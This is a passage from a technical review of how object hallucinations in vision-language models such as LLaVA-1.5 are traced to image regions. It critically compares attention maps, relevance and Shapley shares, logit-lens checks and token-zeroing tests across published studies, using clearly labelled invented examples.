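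*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) had the model InstructBLIP describe images in detail and computed the share of each token's relevance that came from the image. This share was higher for truthful tokens than for hallucinated ones, and it fell as the description grew longer. A token's position alone could produce some of the difference, as it did for the attention scores that Zohrabi and colleagues examined.

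Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used a version of LRP with special rules for transformers. On 100 POPE questions about objects that were present, the image accounted for 0.10 of the relevance behind LLaVA-1.5's answers. This isn't a signed share of the logit, because they first rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1, and it isn't an estimate for hallucinated words, because all the objects were present.

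LIME adjusts the model's internal vectors at each step to move relevance towards the image. It raised the image's part from 0.10 to 0.17, as expected, because it optimises for this. The captions are better evidence of whether it reduces hallucination. The share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although recall also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 25.6% to 21.2% and recall rose slightly. Relying more on the image seems to reduce hallucinations on average, which suggests that relying on it too little contributes to some of them. These results don't show which ones, and LIME might not help when one object looks like another, such as a frisbee that looks like a banana.

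### Measuring influence with gradients

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, use a simpler calculation in a method called GACD. They compute the gradient of the word's logit with respect to each input token, which shows how much the logit would change if the token's vector changed slightly. They add up the absolute values in each token's gradient to get its influence, and then compute:

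visual influence ratio = image influence / (image influence + prompt influence + preceding-text influence)

This usefully separates the prompt from the preceding text. But the absolute values remove the signs, so a region that lowers the score of "fork" counts the same as one that raises it. The influences also don't add up to the logit, because they measure sensitivity rather than contribution. A region may have raised the logit a great deal and still have a small gradient if the model's response to it has levelled off.

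According to the paper's main text, text had more influence than the image on POPE in LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, while the image had more than half of the influence in InternVL2. The supplement gives an image influence of 60% to 100% across the dataset, which is inconsistent with that account. In one mPLUG-Owl2 answer traced token by token, the image's share of the influence was low for punctuation and word endings and higher for objects. The share for objects declined as the text grew, and hallucinations tended to occur where it was low.

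In one exception, InternVL2 hallucinated a "knife" on a table even though the image had most of the influence on that word. Wang, Shen and colleagues attribute this to co-occurrence, which is plausible because the influence of a visible fork or plate would count toward the image's share. Either way, a high image share doesn't mean the object is there.

The study also examined co-occurrence using 100 MSCOCO images that contained a chair but no table and 100 with a table but no chair. mPLUG-Owl2 named the missing object in 47 images (23.5%). In about 15 of those (31.9%), the same visual token had the most influence on both "chair" and "table". The visible object may have led the model to name the missing one, or one visual token may influence many words, whatever part of the image it represents. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often two objects share their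 most influential token when both are present, which the study does not report. The prompt in the published example also asked the model to check for a "dining table" or a "chair", which may have encouraged it to name both.

GACD uses the influence scores to change what the model writes. When the next word is a noun, it finds the visual tokens with the most influence on earlier nouns and reduces their weight relative to the rest of the image. It also stops some captions early, when the visual influence ratio gets low. For LLaVA-1.5 the components had these effects:

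| Components in use | Captions with a hallucinated object | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 99.8 |
| More weight on the image | 46.4% | 95.6 |
| Also less weight on tokens linked to earlier nouns | 46.2% | 95.5 |
| Also early stopping | 41.0% | 85.0 |

Two thirds of the improvement came with early stopping, when the captions also became shorter. The step aimed at co-occurrence removed only 0.2 points, which is weak evidence that the influence scores had located the cause. Co-occurrence could still be common, because the step may have missed the visual tokens that mattered.

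### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input tokens and the winnings are the word's probability. The calculation adds the tokens one at a time in a random order, masking those not yet added. Token j's Shapley value φⱼ is the average change in the word's probability from adding token j, taken over all possible orders. The values of all tokens add up to the difference between the word's probability with every input and with none. There are too many orders to try them all, so programs estimate the average from a sample. The same calculation works with a few whole causes in place of many tokens.

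Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, used Shapley values to compare the two kinds of input. Their measure, MM-SHAP, adds up absolute values on each side:

text share = Σ|φ| over text tokens / Σ|φ| over all tokens

They had developed the measure a year earlier for models that judge whether an image and a text match, and some of those models relied fairly evenly on the two. In the newer models, which write text, the text share on 100 questions about photographs ranged from 85% for mPLUG-Owl3 to 97% for one version of LLaVA-NeXT. It fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers. The image's share therefore depends on the kind of text the model is writing, and a figure from short answers may not apply to captions.

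These shares cover only the image and the prompt. The words the model has already written get no share of their own, so the text share doesn't measure how much they contributed. The study also didn't separate hallucinated words from real ones, so a text share of 90% isn't evidence of a problem, since it may be normal for correct answers too. Comparing a suspect word's text share with those of real object words from the same model would be more informative than comparing it with 50%.

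### Net and gross shares

Signs matter most when parts of the image pull in opposite directions. Return to "fork", with a logit of 8 and invented relevance scores. A patch of glare has +3, the empty tablecloth beside the plate has −2.5, and the words have +7.5 in total. There are two ways to calculate the image's share:

| | Image | Words | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net (signs kept) | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 / 8 = 6% |
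| Gross (absolute values) | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 / 13 = 42% |

The image hardly matters by the net figure, which makes the language prior seem the obvious cause, but it matters a good deal by the gross figure, and neither figure is wrong. If the scores simply added up, removing the whole image would lower the logit by only 0.5, while covering just the glare would lower it by 3. The net share roughly predicts the first result but doesn't reveal the second, and the same is true of the log ratio with and without the image.

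Another problem is that gross shares depend on how finely the method divides the image. If one large patch covered both the glare and the tablecloth, its score would be about 0.5, and the gross share would drop to 6% as well. Smaller patches keep the opposing scores apart and make the image look more important. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore cut the image into roughly as many patches as there were text tokens, usually 36. This makes the comparison more even, but the number of patches is still a convention.

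Net shares can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. If the glare contributed only +1 and the words contributed +9.5, the image's share would be −1.5 / 8, or −19%, and the words' share would be 119%. The zero point of the logit is also arbitrary. Adding 10 to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the total being divided. One way to avoid this is to explain the difference between the logits of "fork" and a rival such as "spoon". Anything that raises both logits equally then cancels out, including much of the effect of grammar.

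Published shares from different methods therefore measure different quantities. The 0.10 for LLaVA-1.5 comes from rescaled relevance, the GACD ratio comes from unsigned gradients, and MM-SHAP gives a gross share of changes in probability. Models can also differ widely within one method. GACD stops a caption at a visual influence ratio of 2.5% for mPLUG-Owl2 and 25% for InstructBLIP, so a ratio of 10% would be well above the threshold for mPLUG-Owl2 but below it for InstructBLIP.

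A low image share means that the method attributes little of the word's score directly to the visual tokens. The image may still have contributed through an earlier word, such as "table", but the method counts that contribution as text, so a low share doesn't show that the language prior produced the word. A high image share is also inconclusive, because it can come from an object the model misread or from a correctly read object that often appears with the hallucinated one.

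The individual scores are more useful than the share because they yield testable predictions. In the example, covering the glare should lower the logit of "fork" by about 3, and covering the tablecloth should raise it by about 2.5. If the logit doesn't change by roughly these amounts, the attribution is a poor guide to what caused the word, however sensible its map looks.

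## Reading a heat map for an object that is not in the image

A heat map lays a word's scores over the photograph, with the highest-scoring regions in the brightest colours. Maps for absent objects often have a bright, compact spot in a plausible place, and they can have one even if the model would have written the word without that region. So if the map for a hallucinated "fork" is bright along the edge of a napkin, that doesn't establish that the model mistook the napkin for a fork.

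### Why the map looks right

Most of these maps show attention weights. At each position in the sequence, the model gives every token it can attend to a score z and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

attention on token j = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The model computes attention weights in many parallel units, called heads, in every layer. To draw a heat map, a program averages the weights on the visual tokens over heads, and sometimes over layers, and arranges them on a grid over the photograph. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so its grid is 24 by 24.

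The program then usually divides each map by its own maximum. If the brightest patch has a weight of 0.050 for a real "dog" and 0.004 for a hallucinated "fork", both patches appear in the same bright red. The weights also have to add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even if no part of the image matches the word. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of attention in almost any context and carry little information about the image.

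An attention map labelled with a word may not be specific to that word. The model computes its attention before it picks the next word, so a map taken at that step is the same whether the model then writes "fork" or "spoon". Only a map taken one step later, from the position of the written word, can differ between the two.

The bright region is often plausibly related to the hallucinated object, too. In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention maps from layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5. A hallucinated "television" had most of its attention on a microwave with a glass panel and a white frame, and a hallucinated "laptop" on a black notebook. The attention for "apple" was spread over a papaya and some kiwis. They describe such regions as visually close to the hallucinated object. However, a hallucinated baseball glove in one of their examples had its attention on a baseball, which often appears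 with a glove but looks nothing like one. A bright spot in a plausible place, like a high image share, therefore doesn't show whether the model misread the region or named an object that often appears with what is there.

The choice of layer also matters, because someone who looks through all 32 layers for the clearest map will probably find a convincing one, even if the object is absent. Che and colleagues picked layer 15 after checking where attention went for objects that were present in 500 MSCOCO images. From layer 10 to layer 25, more than 55% of the attention on the image fell inside the object's bounding box, with the highest share in layer 15. They didn't adjust this figure for the size of the box, and a box that fills half the picture would get 50% of the attention if it were spread evenly. In most other layers, including the last, the attention gathered on a few tokens whatever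 the word was.

### Equal attention for real and hallucinated words

A common explanation for hallucinated objects is that the model attends too little to the image when it names them. *Same Attention, Different Truths* tested this by prompting LLaVA-1.5-7B with "Describe this image." for 500 MSCOCO images. For every word, the study recorded how the model divided its attention between image and text in each layer. It used CHAIR to label the object words as real or hallucinated.

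Words that don't name objects gave the image little attention after the first two layers. Object words followed a different pattern:

| Layers | Attention on the image for object words |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | High, as is attention on the text |
| 3–19 | Fairly low |
| 20–27 | Highest, and above attention on the text |
| 28–32 | Falls again |

In layers 20 to 27, attention to the image was about as high for hallucinated words as for real ones, and their maps had similarly compact bright regions. The study's supplement reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, although attention to the image is highest in different layers (22–29, 19–29 and 15–28, respectively). The difference between hallucinated and real words was not significant in any of the four models.

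This is good evidence that the total amount of attention in these layers is a poor sign of whether an object is in the image. Attention may still play a part in hallucination, because two words can have the same total attention on quite different patches. The comparison also pools words from all parts of the caption, which affects the result.

### Position in the caption

By contrast, *IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that hallucinated words had less attention on the image than real object words. In captions of 500 MSCOCO images by eight models, the difference was 0.1% to 9.7%, depending on the model. Hallucinated words also came later in the caption, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of its length. *IKOD* averaged attention over all heads and layers, a broader measure than the one in *Same Attention, Different Truths*.

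Attention on the image falls as a caption grows. Between the first and last twentieths of the caption, it dropped by 53% to 80% in seven of the eight models and by 26% in the eighth, InstructBLIP. Yang and colleagues explain this with the attention formula above. Every new word adds a term to the sum in the denominator, so the visual tokens get a smaller share even if their own scores stay the same. If the image terms and the text terms each add up to 100, the image gets 50% of the attention. Once the text terms reach 300, it gets 25%.

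Hallucinated words would therefore have less attention on the image because they come later. As a rough calculation, if attention fell steadily by 53% over a caption, a word 4.8 points later would lose about 2.5% of the starting level. With a fall of 80% and a shift of 21.8 points, it would lose about 17%. This assumes a steady decline and combines figures from different models, but the position effect looks large enough to account for the whole observed difference.

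Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the dilution as a cause of hallucination. They merge stored vectors for the text, using the tokens that attend least to the image as anchors, so that less text competes for attention. Across the eight models, average CHAIRᵢ fell from 10.1% to 7.95%, even though the captions grew from 153 to 171 words. But merging also loses detail about what the model has already written, so the improvement could come as easily from the preceding text having less influence as from the model attending more to the image.

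Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position directly. They used 5,000 MSCOCO images and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and averaged attention over layers 5 to 18 and the 20 most attended patches. Over all object words, the real ones had more attention on the image. At most individual positions, however, hallucinated words had as much as real ones or more. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works:

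| | Early words | Late words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real: average attention on the image | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated: number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Hallucinated: average attention on the image | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated words have slightly more attention on the image than correct ones in both parts of the caption. Their overall average is still much lower (0.16 against 0.26) because most of them come late in the caption, where every word has less attention on the image.

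Repetition explains the small gap that remains. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again, and it tends to mention real objects several times and hallucinated ones only once. Suppose that half of the 20 late real words are first mentions with an attention of 0.12 and half are repeats with 0.08, which gives an average of 0.10. If all the late hallucinated words are first mentions with 0.12, leaving out the repeats removes the gap. In Zohrabi and colleagues' data, the difference also largely disappeared among first mentions at the same position.

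The lower attention to the image that Yang and colleagues measured for hallucinated words is weak evidence that the model neglected the image for those words in particular. They compared real and hallucinated words within the same captions, which helps to rule out differences between images but not differences in position. Position also affects how to interpret the equal averages in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. If hallucinated words come later and attention falls with position, equal averages would mean that the model attends to the image slightly more for hallucinated words than for real ones at the same point in the caption.

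Individual attention heads may be informative even where their average is not. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a detector on attention from separate heads and layers, the model's confidence, and each word's position and repetition. They used it to choose between candidate captions or to edit finished ones. Across three such settings, an average of 19.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions had a hallucinated object. The figure rose to 22.0% without the head-level attention and to 36.1% without position and repetition, so position and repetition helped much more than the head-level attention did.

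### Reading the attended patches as words

The content of the attended patches might separate real from hallucinated words even if the amount of attention doesn't. *Same Attention, Different Truths* applied the logit lens to these patches. When LLaVA generated "suitcase" for a suitcase in the photograph, the most attended visual tokens decoded to pieces of words such as "suit" and "lug". When it generated "cell phone" for a blurry patch on the ground, they didn't decode to "cell phone" or anything similar.

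The study turned this into a detector with three steps:

1. Keep the nouns that have an average attention of more than 0.15 on the image in layers 20 to 27.
2. For each of them, take the three visual tokens with the most attention and use the logit lens to find the most likely word for each.
3. Call the noun real if one of those words matches it or is close in meaning, and hallucinated if none does.

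On captions of 500 MSCOCO images by LLaVA-1.5-7B, with CHAIR's labels as the standard, the results were:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens check | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Attention summed over layers 5–18 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Highest logit-lens probability over all patches and layers | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Uncertainty of the word | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The logit-lens check clearly does better than summed attention. Zohrabi and colleagues found that position and repetition had produced the apparent difference in the same layers that summed attention uses, so some of its 0.68 may come from where words appear in the caption. Word position could also help the logit-lens check, because large, obvious objects tend to come early and should be easier to read from their patches than a real but tiny spoon mentioned at the end. Comparing the two methods at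 matched positions would show how much of the logit-lens check's advantage remains.

How well the method works also depends on the model. The F1 score was 0.76 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 0.72 for Shikra-7B and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL, the lens gave meaningful words only in the last one or two layers and often gave unrelated tokens in earlier layers. A failed match in such a model is weak evidence of what the patch contains.

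### A conflict over what the patches contain

Che and colleagues also used the logit lens, but got the opposite result in their main example. LLaVA-1.5 described apples and oranges at a fruit stand that had neither. Starting from the visual tokens with the most attention, the researchers found three whose removal was enough to eliminate both words. All three were in the lower part of a papaya, and the logit lens decoded them as "apple" and "orange".

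By contrast, *Same Attention, Different Truths* states that the attended regions do not decode to the hallucinated word. The two studies looked at different patches and used different standards for a match:

| | Che and colleagues | *Same Attention, Different Truths* |
|---|---|---|
| Attention taken from | Layer 15 | Layers 20–27 |
| Patches | Three whose removal eliminated the words | The three with the most attention |
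| Words considered for each patch | The five most likely | The most likely one |
| Evidence | One illustrated case | Captions of 500 images |

If the lens ranks "fruit" first and "orange" fourth for a patch, that patch would count as a match under the looser standard but might fail the stricter one. The papaya patches were also selected for their effect on the caption, which makes them more likely to be related to oranges.

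The general claim in *Same Attention, Different Truths* is too strong even by its own results. The supplement varies the number of patches that the check considers:

| Patches considered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Recall, the share of hallucinated words that the check catches, falls by 18 percentage points when the check uses the five most attended patches instead of only the top one. So for roughly 18% of hallucinated words, the most attended patch doesn't match the word but one of the next four does. Both studies can be right if only a minority of hallucinated words have a matching patch.

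That minority matters for diagnosis because the check is most likely to miss the clearest cases of misreading. If a model encodes a frisbee as a banana, for example, the patch will decode to "banana" and the check will classify the word as real. Some of the matches may instead be labeling errors, where the lens correctly detects an object that the annotators overlooked.

Finding no patch that decodes to "orange" is less informative, because a patch can push the model towards the word without decoding to it. Che and colleagues note that the lens doesn't identify every visual token that contributes to a hallucination.

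To settle the disagreement, someone would have to apply both ways of choosing patches and both standards to the same hallucinated words, after checking the images by eye. They would also need a baseline, such as how often randomly chosen patches from the same image decode to the word. In a photograph of a fruit stand, for example, a few random patches might well decode to "orange".

The lens does have one advantage over the tests in the previous sections. In LLaVA, what it finds in a patch can't have come from the words the model has written, because the visual tokens come before the prompt and the caption, and a token can receive information only from earlier ones. The information can still come from other patches, so "orange" on a papaya may partly reflect the fruit around it.

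### Masking the attended patches

The masking test in *Same Attention, Different Truths* covered the image patches that received the most attention in layers 20 to 27. The model then wrote a new caption, and the study sorted the hallucinated words by whether the new caption still contained them.

The study called a case visual uncertainty if the word disappeared after the masking, and a contextual prior if it remained. In one case of visual uncertainty, a photograph of a woman and a girl under an umbrella, the model's attention for a hallucinated "handbag" was on folds of clothing and small shadows, which the lens decoded as "bottle". In two cases of contextual priors, the attention for a hallucinated "microwave" in a kitchen was on a patch decoded as "vent", and the attention for a hallucinated "chair" in a hotel bedroom was on a patch decoded as "lamp". The model still produced both words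 after the masking, and its attention moved to other parts of the image. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual priors across the 500 images.

That ratio does not reliably estimate how often each cause occurs, because the model wrote a whole new caption each time, so the text before the word could change along with the image. In one example, LLaVA described a couch and a television on the grass and then wrote "Additionally, there is a bicycle". After the masking, its caption was much shorter and mentioned no bicycle, but it also had no car and no sentence beginning "Additionally". The mask may have removed what had looked like a bicycle, or it may have led to a caption that ended before the bicycle would have come up. Teacher forcing would separate these explanations.

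The two labels are also broader than their names. If a word disappears because the mask covered a correctly recognised companion object, the study still counts it as visual uncertainty. A word that survives the loss of a few patches may still depend on the image, because a second confusing region can remain visible or the rest of the kitchen can be enough to suggest a microwave.

The study's own attempt to reduce hallucinations gives another reason for caution. Its check catches about 80% of hallucinated words, so if masking removed two thirds of those and changed nothing else, there should be about 53% fewer hallucinated words. With masking alone, CHAIRᵢ fell from 20.4% to 13.9%, which is about 37% fewer hallucinated words per real one. The new captions may have contained new hallucinations or lost some real objects.

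For the words that the model still produced after masking, *Same Attention, Different Truths* describes attention as a routine that the model has learned to carry out before naming an object, even when the context has already determined the word. This fits the general pattern, in which attention on the image rises for object words whether or not the object is there. But another explanation fits the examples about as well. Kitchens normally have vents and bedrooms normally have lamps, so the vent patch may have helped to suggest the microwave, and the lamp patch the chair. Masking those patches would then have had little effect because the model could still recognise the room from the rest of the image.

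A second remedy shows that these patches contained readable information about real objects. When the model still produced a hallucinated word after masking, the study mixed the logit-lens scores from the most attended patch into the model's prediction. In the published examples, the model then described "a ventilation system" in the kitchen instead of a microwave, and a lampshade in the bedroom. Using the lens scores alone at that point, without the model's own prediction, worked best. The replacements weren't always good English. Two hallucinated benches beside a car park became "two Hinweis signs", where "Hinweis" is German for "notice".

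### Attention that doesn't depend on the word

Some bright regions have nothing to do with the object at all. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, put different object names into the sentence "There is a/an ___ in this image" and compared the maps. The brightest regions stayed in much the same places whatever the object was. They call this structural bias and estimate it by averaging the attention that a patch receives from all N text tokens:

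bias on patch j = (1/N) · Σᵢ (attention from text token i to patch j)

In LLaVA-NeXT, the bias was much stronger in the first two layers than in later ones. It also appeared in the early layers of InternVL2-8B, which splits large images into many more patches (1,792 in the example shown). The proposed explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1 and training reinforces small initial preferences for certain positions, but this is a hypothesis.

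Subtracting the average in the first two layers and moving some of the freed attention to the remaining patches lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRᵢ from 16.3% to 14.0% and raised its accuracy on POPE from 76.7% to 85.2%. Recall fell from 90.4% to 85.7%, so the model missed more of the objects that were in the image.

These results matter most for maps that include early layers or average over all layers. Maps from layer 15 or layers 20 to 27 probably contain less of this bias, but they still have some attention sinks. The average also contains some correct signal. In a caption that is mostly about a dog, many of the words will attend to the dog, so subtracting the average would remove part of that signal. Jiao and colleagues limit the subtraction to avoid some of this loss, but when reading a single map, it's safer to look at the average alongside the map than to subtract it.

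### Three checks on a map

The easiest check is to look at the numbers before rescaling. Suppose 16% of the attention for "fork" falls on the image, which has 576 patches. The average weight per patch is then about 0.0003. A weight of 0.012 at the napkin's edge would be about 40 times the average, whereas a patch with 0.0006 would look bright after rescaling only because the rest of the map is nearly flat. A high value doesn't confirm that the object is present, because hallucinated words can have as much attention as real ones. In the layer-wise relevance maps of Sun and colleagues, the maximum value separated the two groups hardly better than chance.

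The next check is to draw the map for another absent object, keeping the image and the preceding text the same. For an attention map, this means replacing "fork" with the other word and taking the attention from that word's position. For a gradient or relevance map, it means explaining the other word's logit. It helps to try one object that suits the scene, such as "spoon", and one that doesn't, such as "giraffe". If the napkin is as bright for "giraffe" as for "fork", the brightness isn't specific to forks. If it is bright for "spoon" but not for "giraffe", the region may suggest cutlery or a meal in general. A difference between "fork" and "spoon" is more convincing than one between "fork" and "giraffe", because "giraffe" makes a strange sentence, which could itself change the attention.

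The last comparison is with real object words from the same model's captions. They should be first mentions at about the same position, and the maps should use the same heads and layers. A set of such words shows how much attention a late object word normally has. With invented numbers, the three checks might give:

| Word | Weight on the brightest patch | Weight on the napkin's edge | Total on the image |
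|---|---|---|---|
| "fork", hallucinated | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| "spoon", absent, in the same place | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| "giraffe", absent, in the same place | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| Real first mentions at similar positions, average | 0.013 | – | 0.16 |

The map for "fork" is about as strong as the maps for objects that are in the image, so it gives no sign that the model underused the image. But the napkin would be nearly as bright in a map for "giraffe". Only about 0.002 of the napkin's weight of 0.012 depends on the word, and half of that would also be there for "spoon". The map therefore gives almost no reason to think that the model mistook the napkin for a fork.

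If the napkin were bright only in the heat map for "fork", it would be a good candidate for a region the model misread, and a stronger one if the lens also returned "fork" there. The model might still have written "fork" without the napkin, which we can check only by covering the napkin.

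## Removing the image regions the word depends on

If the word "fork" came from the edge of a napkin, covering the napkin should make it less likely. The test has three steps:

1. Rank the regions of the image by how much they seem to matter for the word, using attention, relevance scores or a search.
2. Cover the top few regions in the image, or replace their visual tokens with a neutral vector.
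3. Run the model again and see whether the word survives.

For the last step, the model can write a new caption, and the word counts as surviving if it appears anywhere in that caption. Alternatively, the test can keep the old caption fixed up to the word (teacher forcing) and measure the change in the word's probability. EAZY, the removal method of Che and colleagues, uses new captions, and many of the doubts about its results come from that choice.

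### Zeroing five visual tokens

For each object word in a LLaVA-1.5 caption, EAZY finds the five visual tokens that receive the most attention from the word in layer 15 and replaces them with zeros. The model then writes a new caption with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so random sampling cannot cause differences between the captions. EAZY classifies the word as hallucinated if it is missing from the new caption and as real if it remains. It then zeroes the tokens for all the words classified as hallucinated and generates a final caption. On average, this changes about 9 of the 576 visual tokens.

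To test the idea, Che and colleagues built Hall-COCO, a set of 200 MSCOCO images that consistently led to hallucinations. GPT-4o searched LLaVA's captions for errors, and human annotators then identified the hallucinated objects. The set has 284 hallucinated and 333 real objects. Zeroing the top five tokens removed 74% of the hallucinated objects and left 68% of the images with no hallucinations. Zeroing eight tokens per word removed about 80% of the hallucinated objects and about 10% of the real ones.

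The researchers conclude that a few visual tokens cause most object hallucinations, but the contrast with real objects supports this less than it appears to. A dog that fills a third of the photograph covers about 190 visual tokens, so zeroing eight of them leaves most of the dog visible, while a patch of glare may cover only three. The real objects that vanished were mostly small or at the edge of the image. Size could therefore explain much of the difference in how real and hallucinated objects respond to zeroing.

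The result also varies between models. For their detection experiment, Che and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, which are enough to work out how many words of each kind vanished:

| Model | Hallucinated words that vanished | Real words that vanished |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73% | 17% |
| Shikra | 45% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | about 40% | 7% |

Most hallucinated words remained in LLaVA-NeXT. In this experiment, recall is the share of real objects that EAZY keeps, although the paper takes this model's recall of 92.67% as a sign that EAZY catches a large proportion of hallucinated objects. The low removal rates don't prove that these models hallucinate for other reasons. LLaVA-NeXT uses 2,880 visual tokens, so five of them cover very little of the image, and Shikra merges 576 patches into 256 tokens, which mixes information from different places.

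Even for LLaVA-1.5, the effect was much smaller on 500 randomly selected MSCOCO images. CHAIRᵢ fell from 14.4% to 11.4%, but it should have fallen to about 5% if zeroing had removed 74% of hallucinated words and 17% of real ones. The new captions may have contained new hallucinations, or the words in Hall-COCO may have been unusually easy to remove.

### When the rest of the caption changes too

The fruit-stand example shows how much of the rest of a caption can change when image tokens are removed. The published version of the study, *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), prints both captions. The original begins with a stand that has "a variety of fruits on display", then mentions bananas and apples, and then a few oranges "in addition to the bananas and apples". After the researchers zeroed the papaya tokens, the opening sentence named "bananas and kiwis" instead, and the rest of the caption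 was about those two fruits.

The original and new captions diverge before either hallucinated word. The model may well have misidentified the papaya patches as apples. But the original caption mentions the oranges in a sentence that builds on the mention of apples, so "oranges" may have disappeared because "apples" did. The new caption can't show whether the papaya contributed directly to "oranges".

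In another example, zeroing a single visual token removed both "baseball glove" and "cell phone" from the caption and corrected the number of cats and cups. One patch is unlikely to have resembled both a glove and a phone. It seems more likely that a small change led the model to generate a different caption, and that at least one of the words disappeared for that reason.

The word for a real object can also disappear because the model rewords its description. LLaVA-1.5 first described a boy "getting ready to swing at a ball". After the zeroing, it described him as about to "swing at a pitch", so the real "ball" counted as removed. Che and colleagues explain that the ball was small enough for the zeroing to hide it completely. That may be right, but the model could also have still recognised the ball and described the scene without using the word.

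Teacher forcing avoids these problems, but it misses any influence that passes through earlier words, as it would if the papaya led to "oranges" only by way of "apples". Running both versions gives more information than either alone:

| In a new caption | Probability with fixed text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Word vanishes | Falls sharply | The region supported the word directly |
| Word vanishes | Barely changes | The region acted through earlier words, or the caption took another course |
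| Word survives | Falls sharply | The region mattered at that point, but the model reached the word another way |
| Word survives | Barely changes | The region made little difference |

### What a vanished word says about the label

EAZY treats a vanished word as a hallucination. How often this is right depends on what share of object words are hallucinated. Suppose a set of captions has 100 object words, 10 of them hallucinated, and removing the image regions eliminates 80% of the hallucinated words and 10% of the real ones. Then 8 hallucinated and 9 real words vanish, so only 8 of the 17 (47%) are hallucinated.

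Hall-COCO hides this problem because 46% of its objects are hallucinated. The next table repeats the calculation for that mix and for ordinary captions, using the CHAIRᵢ values that Che and colleagues measured and the removal rates worked out above:

| Captions | Hallucinated, per 100 object words | Removal rates (hallucinated, real) | Hallucinated words that vanish | Real words that vanish | Share of vanished words that are hallucinated |
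|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix as in Hall-COCO | 46 | 80%, 10% | 36.8 | 5.4 | 87% |
| Example above | 10 | 80%, 10% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary images | 14.4 | 73%, 17% | 10.6 | 14.2 | 43% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, ordinary images | 9.1 | 40%, 7% | 3.6 | 6.7 | 35% |

In ordinary captions, a word that vanishes when these regions are removed is about as likely to name a real object as a hallucinated one, or somewhat more likely. This matters less if someone has already checked that the object is absent. Even then, the vanishing doesn't by itself show that the model misread something in the image, because words for objects that are plainly there vanish too.

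### The estimate of 80% visual bias

Che and colleagues also estimated how often hallucinated objects result from visual bias (an ambiguous image, or a poor match between visual and text features), language prior (including grammar and co-occurrence) or other causes, such as unbalanced training data. They treat a factor as the dominant cause if changing it makes a hallucinated object disappear or change.

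They added noise to the Hall-COCO images, had LLaVA-1.5 write new captions and counted which hallucinated objects were still there. At noise step 300, 20% had survived. Of these, 43% had also survived EAZY's zeroing on the clean image. The estimate follows from those two numbers:

| What happened to the hallucinated object | Calculation | Share | Assigned cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished with noise | 100% − 20% | 80% | Visual bias |
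| Survived noise, vanished with EAZY | 20% × 57% | 11.4% | Other |
| Survived both | 20% × 43% | 8.6% | Language prior |

The 80% is the share of hallucinated objects that didn't reappear in a new caption of a noisy image. Some of them must have come from misread regions. But if the model wrote "chair" because it had already written "table", noise that hides the table can remove both words. "Chair" is then counted as visual bias, even though the study's definitions put co-occurrence under language prior.

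Noise also strengthens the language prior, as the researchers point out, because it leaves the model with less visual information. This can cause the opposite error. In one of their cases, LLaVA-1.5 reported a person where there was only a building reflected in a window. "Person" is so common in captions that the model might also write it for a noisy image. The word would then count as stable, even though the model originally wrote it because of the reflection.

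After only 100 steps of noise, most of the hallucinated objects were new, which Che and colleagues take as further evidence that visual bias drives hallucination. It could equally be evidence for the language prior, since the new objects appeared when the image had become less informative. It also suggests that a moderate disturbance is enough to change which objects a caption mentions. At higher noise levels the captions also became shorter, leaving less room for the original objects.

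The choice of images adds to the uncertainty, because Hall-COCO contains only images that made the model hallucinate consistently. Those images may have stronger visual cues or stronger associations than images that cause an occasional error. No separate evidence supports the label "other" for the 11.4%. These objects persisted under noise and disappeared when EAZY zeroed a few tokens, but that pattern isn't specific evidence of unbalanced training data.

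Shen and colleagues held the text fixed and found that most hallucinated objects hardly depended on the image, which conflicts with the 80% figure. Differences between the models and images may explain part of the conflict, but the different treatment of the text could be enough to produce it. When the model writes a new caption, the image can also affect the object word through earlier words, and the wording can change by accident. Neither result measures the share of hallucinations that come from misread regions, and the 80% figure probably overestimates it.

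### Searching for the regions instead of trusting attention

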